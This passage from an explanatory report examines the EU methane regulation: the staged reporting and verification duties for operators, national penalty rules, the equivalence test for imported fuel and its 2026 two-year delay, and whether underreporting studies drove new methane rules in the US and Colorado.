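For the second step, companies must measure emissions at each source. Where they can't, they must use "specific" factors derived from measurements. The third step adds site-level measurements.

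| What the report must contain | Operated assets | Non-operated assets | Closest OGMP 2.0 level | Where the law is stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-level estimates; generic factors allowed | 5 August 2025 | No report | Level 3 | Compulsory |
| Source-level measurements, or specific factors where measurement isn't possible | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2027 | Level 4 | No stated exemption for small sources; measurement takes priority over calculation |
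| Source-level data plus site-level measurements | 5 February 2027, then 31 May each year | 5 August 2028, then 31 May each year | Level 5 | Independent verification; duty to notify the authorities of discrepancies; public reports |

Each report covers the last calendar year for which data are available. A part-owner has to report an asset only if nobody has already reported it as operated, and it declares emissions in proportion to its stake. The law gives companies two and a half years from when it took effect to reach the third step for assets they operate, and four years for those they don't. OGMP 2.0 allows its members three years and five years respectively.

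Under OGMP 2.0, a company can keep generic factors for its smallest sources and assets. The regulation's article on reporting contains no such exemption, so the owner of the invented site would need better data for its valves and tanks as well as its controllers. In practice, companies may still be able to use the exemption for a while, because they can follow OGMP 2.0's technical guidance until EU standards apply. They can follow only guidance that the partnership had approved by 4 August 2024, which excludes its February 2026 clarification. A company could still argue that the clarification represents "state-of-the-art industry practices", which the law also accepts.

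The law covers less than OGMP 2.0 in one respect. Companies report to the authorities of the EU country where an asset is located, so these duties don't cover a European company's stake in an African gas field.

The strictest measurement rule applies to underground coal mines. Their operators must measure the methane leaving through ventilation shafts and drainage stations continuously, which the regulation defines as at least one reading a minute. This is practical because nearly all the methane leaves through those few outlets, and mines already monitor the gas for safety. Operators of surface mines can use emission factors based on the gas content of the coal deposit, because the methane there seeps out over a wide area.

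### When the two figures disagree

Suppose the invented site's source-level total is now 17 ± 5 tonnes of methane a year, and a drone survey of the whole site gives 40 ± 15 tonnes. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is:

√(5² + 15²) ≈ 16 tonnes

The actual difference is 23 tonnes, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The operator must notify the national authority without delay, investigate, and report the results no later than the next reporting period. It must consider taking further measurements and, where appropriate, correct its figures. If the authority finds the explanation inadequate, it can request more information or further action.

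The duty to investigate applies only to "statistically significant" discrepancies, and the regulation doesn't define a test for significance. If the drone survey's margin were ±30 tonnes, the same 23-tonne difference would not be significant, and the operator would not have to trace it to the open tank hatch. A company could avoid an investigation by choosing an imprecise instrument, unless the EU's technical standards set a minimum precision.

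The article on reporting also doesn't specify how many sites a company must measure, or how often. It lists "extrapolation of results" among the possible causes of a discrepancy, which suggests that lawmakers expected companies to measure a sample of sites.

Separate rules on leaks and flares should lead operators to find some faults between site measurements. In the more sensitive of two types of leak survey, operators check components up close and must repair any above-ground component that emits at least 1 gram of methane an hour. They have five days to attempt a repair and 30 to finish it, with exceptions for safety and other reasons. They must also inspect regularly used flares every 15 days or monitor them by other means, so an unlit flare, which would not show up in a factor-based report, should not go unnoticed for months.

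### Who checks the reports

The reports due in August 2025 and February 2026 required no outside check. From the third step onwards, starting in February 2027, a company must have a verifier assess its report before submitting it. The verifier reviews the choice of emission factors, the sampling, the statistics and the company's quality controls, and visits sites where relevant, sometimes unannounced. If the report complies, the verifier issues a statement giving "reasonable assurance". Otherwise the company must revise the report.

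A verifier can't own an operator or importer, belong to one, or have any other relationship with one that could affect its impartiality. Verification firms need accreditation from a national accreditation body, which also approves testing laboratories. A country may also authorise individuals as verifiers, through a different authority. Some conflict of interest remains, because operators and importers arrange their own verification and can presumably switch verifiers.

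The regulation doesn't require verifiers to take their own methane measurements. National authorities can take them during inspections, which is a stronger check. The authorities had to complete the first routine inspections by 5 May 2026 and must return at least every three years, or within ten months if they find a serious breach. They publish a report on each inspection.

Authorities must also publish companies' emissions reports within three months of receiving them, although companies can withhold trade secrets. The reports include the type and location of emission sources, so outside researchers should be able to compare their own measurements of a site with the company's figures. OGMP 2.0's confidentiality usually prevents such comparisons.

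Anyone can submit a complaint to the authority, which must investigate within ten months if the complaint contains enough evidence. An environmental group could therefore trigger an inspection by submitting footage of a venting tank. In the United States, by contrast, the EPA has proposed abolishing the programme that gives outsiders a similar role.

### Penalties on paper and in national law

The regulation sets principles for penalties and leaves each country to write them into national law. Fines must at least cancel the financial benefit of breaking the rules and rise for repeated serious offences. Authorities must be able to confiscate profits, issue public warnings and impose recurring payments until a company complies, provided this doesn't endanger energy supplies. Administrative fines can reach 20% of a company's annual turnover.

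Industry associations have called this an "unmanageable liability", mainly for importers. Piria, whose paper an environmental network supported, replies that authorities could lawfully impose the maximum only for deliberate, exceptionally serious and repeated violations that a company refuses to remedy. But the regulation only requires authorities to consider intent, repetition and cooperation "as appropriate", and doesn't reserve the maximum for companies that fail on all three. Fines must be proportionate, however, so a company that made an honest mistake would have strong grounds to appeal.

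For ordinary cases, Piria and colleagues have proposed a starting point of €6,000 for each tonne of methane associated with an offence. If the invented site's owner concealed the extra 23 tonnes, the fine would start at €138,000. National laws may produce very different amounts. Piria compared the rules in five countries at the end of November 2025:

| Country | Status of penalty rules | Main strength or weakness |
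|---|---|---|
| Denmark | In force | All the required powers; a fee on companies pays for enforcement |
| Hungary | In force | No power to confiscate profits, issue public warnings or impose continuing payments |
| Italy | Draft | All the required powers, but low minimum fines |
| Czechia | Draft, stalled | Caps continuing payments at around €200,000 in total |
| Romania | Draft, stalled | No penalty listed for failing to reconcile source-level and site-level figures |

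The Romanian omission matters most for measurement, because an operator there could break EU law by ignoring a large discrepancy and still face no fine. The Romanian draft sets a fine of 15,000 to 30,000 lei (roughly €3,000 to €6,000) for failing to carry out the measures that an inspection report requires, but repairs could easily cost more than that.

### The first reporting rounds

Some governments were not ready to receive the reports. Member states had until 5 February 2025 to name an authority. On 17 July, 19 days before the first reports were due, the European Commission (2025) began legal proceedings against nine countries that had not appointed an authority and notified the Commission, including Italy, Spain, Austria and Ireland. BTA's *EC Urges Bulgaria, Austria to Comply with Methane Regulation* describes a second warning to Bulgaria and Austria, the last step before the Commission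 can take them to court. Bulgaria has since designated its energy minister, according to BTA's *Energy Minister Designated Competent Authority under EU Regulation*.

The regulation also met political resistance. In June 2025, seven governments, mostly from central and eastern Europe, asked the Commission to include the regulation in its programme for simplifying EU laws, as Agence Europe's *Seven Member States put forward recommendations for simplifying ‘methane’ regulation* reported.

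The most detailed account of the first round comes from Germany. Bloomberg's *Europe’s First Bid to Track Methane Emissions Is Falling Short* (2025) reports that only about two-thirds of the country's gas distributors had filed by late October 2025, nearly three months after the deadline. Germany's reported emissions from distribution networks, 7,700 tons, may have been about 30% too low. The missing filings would explain roughly that shortfall if the missing companies were of average size, so it isn't evidence that the companies that filed underestimated their emissions.

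The environment ministry replied that the response rate in a first year is "typically not yet perfect". An association representing most of the distributors complained of a heavy burden "with little benefit to show". Any benefit to the companies should come later, when they start measuring.

Much less is known about the February 2026 round, in which operators had to start measuring without finished EU standards. The regulation requires the Commission to request these standards from European standards organisations, and allows it to write technical rules itself if they don't produce them. The *EU Methane Regulation joint statement* (2026), published in June by Cefic, the chemical industry's trade association, still described the necessary standards and methodologies as "currently missing". The statement was part of a campaign to postpone the import rules, but a lack of common standards would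 also make it hard to compare reports from EU operators.

Verification may be the next bottleneck. European Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, scheduled its *Workshop on Regulation (EU) 2024/1787 on the reduction of methane emissions* for 3 June 2026, eight months before the first verified reports were due. The agenda included the standards for accrediting verifiers and the national bodies' views on providing accreditation. This suggests the accreditation system was still at an early stage, though it doesn't show how many verifiers will be available. If there are too few, operators could miss the deadline even after taking all their measurements.

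Enforcement was also behind schedule. Governments were supposed to notify the Commission of their penalty rules by August 2025, but most still had none in July 2026, when the Commission acknowledged in *Questions and answers on a set of recommendations* that implementation "is lagging". The Commission advised countries to suspend penalties from 2027 to 2029, but only for importers' obligations, according to the title of *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1835* (2026). The two-year delay reported in The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026) is also for importers.

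EU operators therefore still have to submit verified site-level data by 5 February 2027. Their rules could change too. In *Implementation solutions for the import requirements of Regulation (EU) 2024/1787* (2025), a note to the Council of the EU, the Commission said it was also "identifying challenges and options" for emissions inside the EU.

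## How the EU equivalence test for imported fuel works, and why it was delayed

The verified reports that EU operators must file from February 2027 will cover little of the fuel that Europeans use, because the EU imports most of its oil and gas. EU authorities can't inspect a well in Texas or Algeria, so the methane regulation places duties on importers, the companies that bring the fuel onto the EU market. An importer must eventually show MRV equivalence, meaning the foreign producer monitors, reports and verifies its methane emissions as strictly as an EU operator does. This test was due to start on 1 January 2027, but in November 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it by two years.

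### What importers must report

The duties become stricter over time. These are the dates that the European Parliament and Council originally set:

| From | What an importer must do |
|---|---|
| 5 May 2025, then 31 May each year | Tell the national authority where the fuel came from and how its producer measures methane |
| 1 January 2027 | Show that fuel bought under newer contracts comes from producers with equivalent MRV |
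| 5 August 2028 | Report the methane intensity of the fuel's production |
| 5 August 2030 | For contracts concluded or renewed after this date, show that methane intensity is below an EU limit |

Each year, an importer names the exporter, the producer, and the countries where the fuel was produced and through which it travelled. The importer also states whether the producer measures emissions at source and site level, which IPCC tier or OGMP 2.0 level the producer uses, and whether an independent verifier has checked the data, and attaches the producer's latest emissions report. An importer that can't get this information must explain why and describe its efforts to obtain it, so it can meet this first duty while knowing very little about its fuel.

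The equivalence test is harder to satisfy, but it applies in full only to contracts signed or renewed since 4 August 2024, when the regulation took effect. For older contracts, importers must make "all reasonable efforts" to obtain equivalent MRV, such as by amending the contract, and report the results each year. A company that signed a 20-year gas contract in 2023 could keep importing unmeasured gas into the 2040s if its supplier refused to change the terms.

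The limits on methane intensity will also apply to EU producers. The Commission has to publish a calculation method by August 2027 and assess possible limits by August 2029. It must then set separate maximum values for oil, gas and coal.

These limits would work badly without equivalent MRV. Suppose two producers each sell a million tonnes of gas a year and each emit 5,000 tonnes of methane. One measures its emissions and reports an intensity of 0.5%. The other uses outdated emission factors and reports 2,000 tonnes, an intensity of 0.2%. A limit of 0.3% would exclude the producer with the accurate figure and admit the other.

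### A public database and satellite alerts

Importers get most of their paperwork from producers, so the regulation also requires the Commission to publish information about those producers. The Commission had to set up a free public database by 5 February 2026. It lists importers, the countries and producers that supply them, and whether each country has its own methane rules. By August 2026 the Commission also had to publish methane performance profiles of countries and companies, and update them every year. Each profile must assess the quality of the emissions data, including the OGMP 2.0 level where relevant.

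Authorities must keep the evidence on equivalence and methane intensity confidential, so outsiders will probably not be able to check the proof behind a particular contract, though they will be able to compare producers.

The regulation also provides for a public monitoring tool based on satellite data. When the Commission learns of a super-emitter, it must notify the country concerned and, where feasible, the producer, and ask what they are doing about it. It can't fine a foreign producer that ignores the request. But the profiles must describe these events and the response, so a buyer could find out that a supplier had left a large leak unrepaired.

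### Two routes to equivalence

Under the country route, the Commission recognises an exporting country's rules as equivalent. The country must require source-level and site-level measurement, regular reports and independent verification, and must supervise and enforce these rules effectively. Importers of its fuel then do not need to prove equivalence for each contract. The Commission can withdraw recognition if the country has not met the conditions for at least 12 months.

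This route would save importers a lot of work, but the largest exporters may not qualify. The United States doesn't require companies to reconcile their Subpart W reports with site-level measurements, and the EPA has proposed to suspend most of those reports until 2034. A country with a suitable law could also fail the test if it didn't enforce that law.

Under the producer route, a company can qualify even if its government has no methane rules. It must either follow monitoring and reporting measures equivalent to those for EU operators or report at Level 5, the highest level of OGMP 2.0. Either way, it also needs independent verification equivalent to the EU's. OGMP 2.0's own review of a Level 5 report may not be enough. Its Gold Standard is not enough, because a company can hold it with Level 4 data.

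### One cargo from many wells

The producer route assumes that an importer knows who produced its fuel. With American LNG, it often can't know this from the gas itself.

Suppose a ship leaves the Gulf Coast for Europe with LNG containing 70,000 tonnes of methane. Small pipelines carried the gas from thousands of wells to processing plants, which mixed the output of several operators. Long-distance pipelines then mixed the gas from many plants. At the export terminal, the operator cooled the gas into a liquid and stored it in tanks that still held earlier deliveries. No laboratory test can now distinguish one producer's gas from another's.

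The gas also changed owners along the way. The exporter bought half of it directly from a producer in the Haynesville field and 30% from companies in the Permian. It bought the remaining 20% from a trader at a pipeline hub, who had bought it from other traders. The table applies loss rates from the field studies to each part of this invented cargo:

| Origin | Methane in the cargo (tonnes) | Share of gas lost in production | Methane emitted (tonnes) |
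|---|---|---|---|
| Haynesville producer | 35,000 | 0.9% | 315 |
| Permian companies | 21,000 | 3.2% | 672 |
| Unknown, bought at a hub | 14,000 | 0.9% to 8% | 126 to 1,120 |
| Total | 70,000 | | 1,113 to 2,107 |

The unidentified fifth of the cargo could nearly double the emissions associated with the whole shipment. Regional averages are also not enough for the importer, because the regulation applies the equivalence test to each producer's MRV. A company with excellent measurements can operate beside one that still relies on emission factors.

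### Certificates and tracking

The Commission addressed this problem in the December 2025 note that the Council of the EU circulated to governments. When an importer can identify the producer, directly or through intermediaries, each seller can pass the methane data to the next buyer along with the contract. This would work for the Haynesville gas and probably for the Permian gas.

For mixed supplies, the Commission proposed either certification or a method it calls "trace-and-claim". National authorities had examined both options together and found them workable. The note doesn't describe how either would operate, so the following description is based on how such systems generally work.

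In a certification system, an independent body checks a fuel producer's MRV and issues certificates for the volume produced. The importer of the invented cargo would need certificates for 70,000 tonnes of methane. If the rules allowed companies to trade certificates separately from the fuel, the importer could cover the hub gas with certificates from a producer whose gas was not on the ship.

A tracking system follows the actual sales more closely. The producer creates a record for a volume of gas, including its methane data, and each seller passes the record to the next buyer. The importer then claims the volume when it brings the fuel into the EU. For the hub gas, every trader in the chain would have to take part, because one missing record would break the link to the producer.

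Both systems need a registry that cancels a certificate or record once someone has used it. Otherwise a seller could use the same tonne of measured gas to cover two cargoes. Neither system can make the figures it carries more accurate. If a Level 5 report missed a failed storage tank, the certificate would repeat a figure that was too low.

A bigger weakness is that exporters could comply by reassigning gas they already measure. In 2024, assets at Level 5 supplied 13% of US oil and gas production, and the EU buys only a small part of US gas. With independent verification, exporters might be able to assign enough of this measured gas to Europe and sell the unmeasured gas elsewhere. Importers would then pass the test without anyone measuring another well. This possibility also weakens the claim that the rules would cut off American gas, though it doesn't help countries with little Level 5 production.

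### From no amendment to a two-year delay

At a meeting of energy ministers in June 2025, several governments raised concerns about the importers' duties, but the Commission initially indicated that it didn't support reopening the regulation, according to EDF Europe's *Council Confirms Right Course on Methane Regulation* (2025). In its December note, the Commission still argued that reopening it "would create unnecessary uncertainty".

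In June 2026, ministers from four exporting countries, the United States, Qatar, Nigeria and Algeria, kept up the pressure on EU leaders with an open letter (US Department of Energy, *U.S., Qatar, Nigeria, and Algeria Warn Proposed E.U. Methane Regulations Could Disrupt*, 2026). Colman, Munster and Schonhardt (2026), in *‘Can you help us?’*, reported that American oil executives had asked President Trump for help against the European rules. In July the Commission recommended that governments suspend penalties for importers until 2029, but it did not change the start date.

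In early October, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that exporters would get another year to prepare, according to Enerdata's *The EU delays methane compliance requirements for exporters by one year* (2026). The Commission formally proposed the delay on 14 October. It argued that conflict in the Middle East had raised energy prices and the risk of shortages, as reported in Xinhua's *EU proposes one-year delay to methane import rules* (2026). The United States and France had pressed for a delay, according to B.T.'s *EU vil udsætte nye regler for metanudledning med et år* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters.

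On 22 October, Kazakhstan and Guyana joined the original four countries in a new letter. EconoTimes' *Six Countries Ask EU to Delay Parts of Methane Rules* (2026) lists three requests: a pause while the EU develops ways to comply, protection for new contracts, and no penalties in the meantime. On the same day, Parliament voted 341 to 225, with six abstentions, for a three-year delay. It wanted to keep earlier deadlines for supplies linked to countries under EU import restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *EU Parliament Backs Three-Year Delay to Methane Rules for Energy Imports* (2026). The new letter came too late to have caused the vote, but the June letter had already made the same requests.

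National governments supported the Commission's shorter delay on 6 November (The Brussels Times, *EU delays methane emissions rules amid energy security concerns*, 2026). Negotiators from both institutions agreed on a two-year delay on 19 November.

| Version | Equivalence test starts | First proof due |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 regulation | 1 January 2027 | 31 May 2028 |
| Commission proposal and Council position (one year) | 1 January 2028 | May 2029 |
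| Parliament position (three years) | 1 January 2030 | 31 May 2031 |
| Provisional deal (two years) | 1 January 2029 | May 2030 |

Parliament approved the deal on 26 November by 341 votes to 224, with 31 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times, the Council still had to formally endorse the text before it could appear in the EU's Official Journal. The negotiators intended the amendment to take effect before the end of 2026. Without a published amendment, the original start date of 1 January 2027 would still apply.

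### Why a 2029 rule needs no proof until 2030

The two dates in the deal are consistent because importers report on the previous year's supplies. Under the original law, an importer would have reported by 31 May 2028 on fuel supplied in 2027. It will now report by the end of May 2030 on fuel supplied in 2029.

Importers have to comply when the rule starts, not 17 months later. The producer of a cargo that arrives in January 2029 under a newer contract should already have equivalent MRV, although the authorities may not see the evidence until 16 months later. An importer that waits until 2030 to ask for data could find that its supplier never took the necessary measurements.

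The delay also removes some contracts from the test altogether. For example, the original rule would have covered the 2027 and 2028 deliveries under a three-year supply contract signed in 2025. Under the deal, that contract will end before the test begins.

Methane intensity reporting also moves back two years, to 5 August 2030, for both importers and EU producers (The Brussels Times, *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures*, 2026). Under the original timetable, the Commission would have had a year of intensity reports before assessing possible limits in August 2029. Unless that assessment is also postponed, it will now take place before companies file their first reports.

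### The case for delay

The exporting countries have considerable leverage. According to the US Department of Energy's *Kazakhstan and Guyana Join International Coalition Calling for Delay of EU Methane* (2026), four of the six signatories supplied about 37% of the EU's crude oil imports in 2025, and four supplied nearly half of its gas imports. If even some of them had sold their fuel elsewhere during a shortage, European prices could have risen.

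In their June letter, the ministers cited an industry analysis that found nearly all EU oil imports, and a significant amount of gas, would fail the test from January 2027. They didn't name the analysis, so outsiders can't check its assumptions. It may have counted fuel under older contracts, for which importers need only make reasonable efforts. But OGMP 2.0's data support the general point, since the partnership expected only about a quarter of the world's oil and gas to come from Level 5 assets in 2027. Producers can qualify without joining the partnership, but they would need measurements of similar quality.

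The ministers also made a good case against relying on lenient enforcement instead of a delay. In its December note, the Commission had invited governments to adjust penalties if supplies were disrupted or costs rose, but an importer that didn't comply would still be breaking the law. The ministers argued that companies wouldn't knowingly sign contracts that violated it, particularly contracts that could last for years and be worth tens of billions of euros. The Commission's recommendation was also non-binding, so importers couldn't be sure how 27 national authorities would act years later.

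The lack of guidance made this risk worse. The ministers wrote in June that there was "no viable path to compliance", although six months earlier the Commission had identified two methods for mixed fuel that it and the national authorities considered workable. But the Commission also acknowledged that each authority would decide whether an importer had complied, so an exporter could spend money on certificates that the authority in its customer's country later rejected.

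The two sides also disagreed about cost, though neither gave an estimate. The ministers called significant effects on supply and prices "a certainty", while the Commission wrote that certification or tracking needn't add significant costs. Certification and tracking are only part of the total, since a producer that still uses emission factors would first have to pay for source-level and site-level measurements.

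### The case against delay

Environmental groups rejected the argument about supply. In its June 2025 briefing *The EU Methane Regulation*, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, called concerns about energy security unfounded, citing trends in gas demand and the EU's efforts to diversify its suppliers. The briefing predates the 2026 energy crisis, so it can't show that the rules would have been safe to apply during it.

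EDF Europe's *Energy Council Signals Shift to Delivery on EU Methane Regulation* argues that the Commission's methods let importers verify compliance without heavy administrative burdens or supply risks, especially if governments apply penalties pragmatically. This is persuasive for a single LNG cargo if the importer can buy certificates that its authority accepts, but less so for suppliers that have no measured production to certify. As a member of OGMP 2.0's Steering Group, EDF also has an interest in rules that reward Level 5 reporting.

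The delay also weakens the incentive to measure. A producer that paid for site surveys and verification before 2027 could have expected an advantage in the European market, but its competitors can now put off the same expense for two more years and still sell to the same customers. *EU Weighs Delaying Methane Rules as Energy Prices Rise* (McKenna, 2026) reports that investor groups and climate policy experts warned against weakening the regulation.

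EU producers have a similar complaint. Under the original timetable, importers would have had to prove equivalence about 16 months after EU operators filed their first verified site-level reports. The gap is now about 40 months, during which European companies will pay for measurements that their foreign competitors may not need. The delay to intensity reporting doesn't reduce this gap because it helps EU producers and importers equally.

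Companies may also doubt that the new date will hold. The Commission must review the regulation by 1 January 2028, a year before the test is due to start. It will consider whether there are enough independent verifiers and whether the rules threaten energy supplies. Companies and governments might cite either problem to argue for another postponement, and a producer that expects one has little reason to start measuring now.

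Exporters got only part of what they requested. The deal gives them more time, and the Commission's earlier recommendation addresses penalties, but the test still covers contracts signed since August 2024. The ministers had wanted protection for new contracts signed while the EU was changing the rules.

Missing guidance is the best reason for a delay, because companies can't reliably meet a standard if they don't know what evidence authorities will accept. But it supports a delay that ends a set period after the EU approves certification and tracking methods, whereas a fixed two-year delay helps only if the Commission and national authorities finish that work in time. The supply argument is strongest for exporters with almost no measured production, and much weaker for American gas.

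### How much methane is at stake

The equivalence test doesn't require any producer to emit less, but it could reduce emissions indirectly. Companies that measure their sites find leaks they can repair, and buyers and regulators can pressure suppliers whose emissions they know. The delay's effect on emissions therefore depends on what producers would have done in 2027 and 2028 if the test had applied.

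Suppose a group of importers buys 100 billion cubic metres of gas a year under newer contracts. If the gas is nearly all methane, it weighs about 68 million tonnes. At the 1.6% loss rate that the MethaneAIR flights found in American production areas, producing it would emit about 1.1 million tonnes of methane a year. The amount that a two-year delay would add to the atmosphere varies greatly with the producers' response:

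| What producers would have done without the delay | Extra methane emitted because of the delay |
|---|---|
| Assigned gas they already measured to Europe | None |
| Cut their emissions by a tenth from the start | About 0.2 million tonnes |
| Cut their emissions by a quarter from the start | About 0.5 million tonnes |

A cut of a quarter is probably too optimistic for the first two years, since producers need time to measure their sites and make repairs. Even with a cut that large, the extra 0.5 million tonnes would be about 0.3% of the IEA's estimate of two years of methane emissions from the world's oil and gas operations. The calculation leaves out oil and coal, and countries with higher loss rates than the American areas would have more methane to save.

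The eventual limits on methane intensity could have a larger effect, because a producer above the limit would have to cut its emissions or lose European customers. If the delay to measurement also leads the EU to postpone or weaken those limits, the harm could be much greater than that from two years of missed repairs.

The delay's effect may show first among the companies that were preparing for 2027. OGMP 2.0 expected most of Qatar's production to reach Level 5 by that year, but Qatar's energy minister signed both letters asking for more time. If Qatar's producers meet the forecast anyway, the EU deadline was probably not their main reason for measuring.

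## Whether the contradicting measurements caused the new rules

Researchers found that reported methane totals were too low, and the United States, Canada and Europe then adopted rules requiring better data. This order suggests that the findings caused the rules, but in those years instruments also improved, governments changed, and investors and gas buyers began asking for better figures. Any of these changes could also explain the rules.

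### The order of events

Several of the early dates below come from *Breaking ranks* (Drahos, 2025), a study of how American oil and gas companies responded to federal methane regulation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Studies begin to suggest that official US figures are too low |
| April 2016 | The EPA raises its estimate for gathering stations after field measurements |
| June 2016 | The EPA limits methane emissions from new oil and gas facilities |
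| June 2018 | Alvarez and colleagues estimate US emissions at about 60% above the EPA's inventory |
| September 2019 | The EPA proposes removing the methane limits |
| 2021 | Congress restores the limits; Colorado caps greenhouse gas emissions per barrel produced |
| August 2022 | Congress orders the EPA to base company reports on empirical data |
| July 2023 | Colorado adopts a rule to verify companies' figures |
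| 2024 | Canada adds aerial measurements to its inventory; the EPA revises Subpart W; the EU Methane Regulation takes effect |
| September 2025 | The EPA proposes suspending most Subpart W reports |

The studies came before the reporting rules, so they could have caused them. But six years passed between the 2018 estimate and the revised Subpart W. Fifteen months after that estimate appeared, the EPA also proposed removing its methane limits, although the evidence of underreporting was stronger than when it adopted them.

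The sequence also combines three kinds of decision. Governments can limit emissions, require companies to report them differently, or change how they calculate national totals. A study might be enough for a government to change its national total but not enough for it to make companies pay for measurements.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
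| The measurements forced the change | Rules come soonest where the gap is largest, and last as long as the gap does |
| Better and cheaper instruments made it possible | Governments of all parties act once the technology is ready, and have little reason to reverse |
| A new government or law supplied the power | Rules follow elections and statutes, and weaken when power changes hands |
| Buyers and investors wanted comparable figures | Exporters and publicly traded companies move first, and governments respond to them |
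| Large companies preferred one standard | Large companies support uniform rules wherever they operate, and governments respond to them |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For instance, measurements could give a government a reason to use the powers granted by a new law. Comparing cases can show that one cause was not enough alone, but not exactly how much each one contributed.

### The American reversals

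The federal record is strong evidence that measurements alone did not force the change. The EPA proposed suspending company reports while emissions were probably still 1.4 to 1.8 times its own figures. It cited the cost to companies and the programme's limited value to the agency's work, not new evidence that the old calculations were accurate.

Its reasons for loosening the emission limits were similar. *Trump plans to loosen restrictions on methane emissions from oil drilling* (Brown and Gruver, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to encourage drilling while it faced criticism over fuel prices during the war in Iran. *After a Decade of Efforts to Regulate Methane* (Baddour, 2026) notes that President Trump rolled back or blocked methane rules in both of his terms.

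Changes of government fit this record much better. The Obama administration introduced the limits, the first Trump administration removed them, and Congress restored them under President Biden. The 2022 law and the revised Subpart W also date from Biden's presidency, while the proposals to suspend reports and loosen limits date from Trump's second term. There were only a few changes of president in this period, but each change in policy direction followed one.

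Politics decided when the rules came and how long they lasted, but the measurements probably shaped their content. The 2022 law required reports to reflect each facility's total emissions, which suggests Congress believed that existing reports did not. The 2024 rule then added large accidental releases and unburnt methane in engine exhaust, both of which field researchers had identified as missing or underestimated.

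### What industry insiders said

Drahos provides the most detailed evidence of how the studies influenced companies. Drahos held 71 confidential interviews between 2022 and 2024, including 13 with company representatives and 15 with trade associations, and also used thousands of pages of internal API, ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP and Shell documents that a congressional inquiry released. The analysis uses process tracing, which means reconstructing decisions step by step and checking possible causes against what the participants said and wrote.

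The industry publicly opposed the Obama administration's limits. When the first Trump administration set out to remove them, 12 companies declared support for federal methane regulation, beginning with ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Equinor. Drahos found several reasons for the split:

- Finding and fixing leaks had become cheaper, and some large companies were already doing it.
- Companies that worked in several states disliked following different rules in each. Dominion Energy, which owned interstate pipelines, said in 2019 that it preferred "a consistent and rigorous national standard".
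- Large companies feared that other producers' leaks were damaging the reputation of natural gas.
- Investors were pressing them to act. In late 2015, 37 investors with $100 billion in assets backed a letter to companies about methane. By August 2019, 140 investors with more than $5.5 trillion were asking companies to support federal regulation.

The underreporting studies contributed to the last two. They gave environmental groups evidence for a campaign, the groups recruited investors, and the investors pressured companies. Small and privately owned producers faced much less of this pressure, and most of the industry still supported deregulation.

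The EPA removed the methane limits even though some companies had changed their minds about them. API began to support federal regulation only in 2021, when Democrats controlled Congress and new rules looked inevitable. Its internal documents and public statements show that it wanted "a seat at the table". In 2025 most of the large companies and trade groups that commented asked the EPA to keep its reporting programme, but they also have not persuaded it so far. Investor pressure and a preference for one standard can explain why companies made these requests, but they don't explain the government's decisions.

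Large companies' support for uniform rules also has limits. InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying, found that the oil and gas industry opposed the verification and reporting duties in the proposed EU regulation. Companies may favour a common standard mainly when it would replace a patchwork of existing rules, and less when it would add strict new duties.

Drahos's study is only indirect evidence here, because it covers limits on emissions rather than reporting rules and explains companies' positions rather than officials' decisions. The interviewees were also describing events from up to a decade earlier and had reasons to present their motives well. For example, some executives accused the largest companies of backing regulation to drive out smaller competitors, but people at companies that had supported it denied this. There is little research on the reporting rules.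 The UCLA Emmett Institute (2025) found very few efforts to examine carefully what the new methane data mean for regulators.

### Colorado

Colorado's measurement rule grew out of an emission limit. In 2021 the state's Air Quality Control Commission capped the greenhouse gases that companies may emit per barrel of oil and gas produced, as Crompton, Manful-Sam and colleagues (2023) explain in *Colorado (CDPHE/AQD) Rule Making Verifying Methane Emissions Reporting*. They describe a lack of rigorous and transparent data as one of the biggest barriers to reducing methane, ahead of money or technology. A company that exceeded the cap could still report meeting it if its emission factors left out its worst leaks.

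In July 2023 the commission unanimously approved a rule for checking the figures. The rule was due to take effect at the start of 2025, together with the first emission target, according to ALL4 (2023), an environmental consultancy. Producers must now compile a "measurement-informed" inventory, and the text of the rule, *State-Only Greenhouse Gas Intensity Program for Oil and Natural Gas Upstream Segment*, allows two methods. By default, a company adjusts its reported methane using a factor that the state publishes each year. It can instead run its own measurement programme. The state issued guidance for both methods in April 2024, according to the IEA's *Colorado Oil and Gas Methane Intensity Verification Protocol* (2025).

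If the state's factor multiplied reported emissions by 1.5, the invented gas site's 12.7 tonnes would become about 19. This could correct the industry's total, but the default route would apply a standard correction to every company on it, whether or not the company had an open tank hatch. As with the optional measurements in Subpart W, letting companies choose could also bias the total unless the state set the default high enough.

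The official reason for the rule was enforcement. Martha Rudolph, who presided over the hearing, said it would measure emissions accurately "to ensure that the industry is meeting its regulatory obligations", as quoted in *Colorado Adopts First-of-its-Kind Measures to Verify Oil, Gas GHG Emissions* from ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies. Colorado's plan called for the industry to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 36% by 2025 and 60% by 2030, and the state needed reliable figures to know whether the industry was making those cuts. Environmental groups also distrusted the companies. A media release from Earthworks, a group that investigates oil and gas pollution, includes the warning that the industry "will not produce reliable data without strong oversight".

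The gap between measured emissions and the EPA's estimates was not especially large in Colorado. Sherwin and colleagues' estimates for parts of the state were about the same as the EPA's or lower, although the later MethaneAIR flights gave a higher figure. In the Permian, which lies partly in Texas, a satellite measured four times the EPA's figure, yet Texas has no greenhouse gas reporting requirement of its own. If the size of the gap determined which states acted, Texas should have acted first. These comparisons use the federal inventory, so the gap between measurements and companies' reports to Colorado could be different.

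The contrast with Texas also counts against some other explanations. Both states had access to the same instruments and were under the same federal government. EDF's *Taking the Guesswork out of Methane Pollution Reporting* links Colorado's protocol to demand from global gas markets for lower methane intensity, but that demand should affect Texas at least as much, since it is a centre of US gas exports. The clearest differences are that Colorado had a cap and a state government that wanted to enforce it.

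Colorado was still developing its programme after the EPA proposed to suspend federal reporting. In February 2026 the state changed the emission timelines for small operators (Carlson, 2026, *Colorado Regulation 7 Update April 2026*).

### Canada

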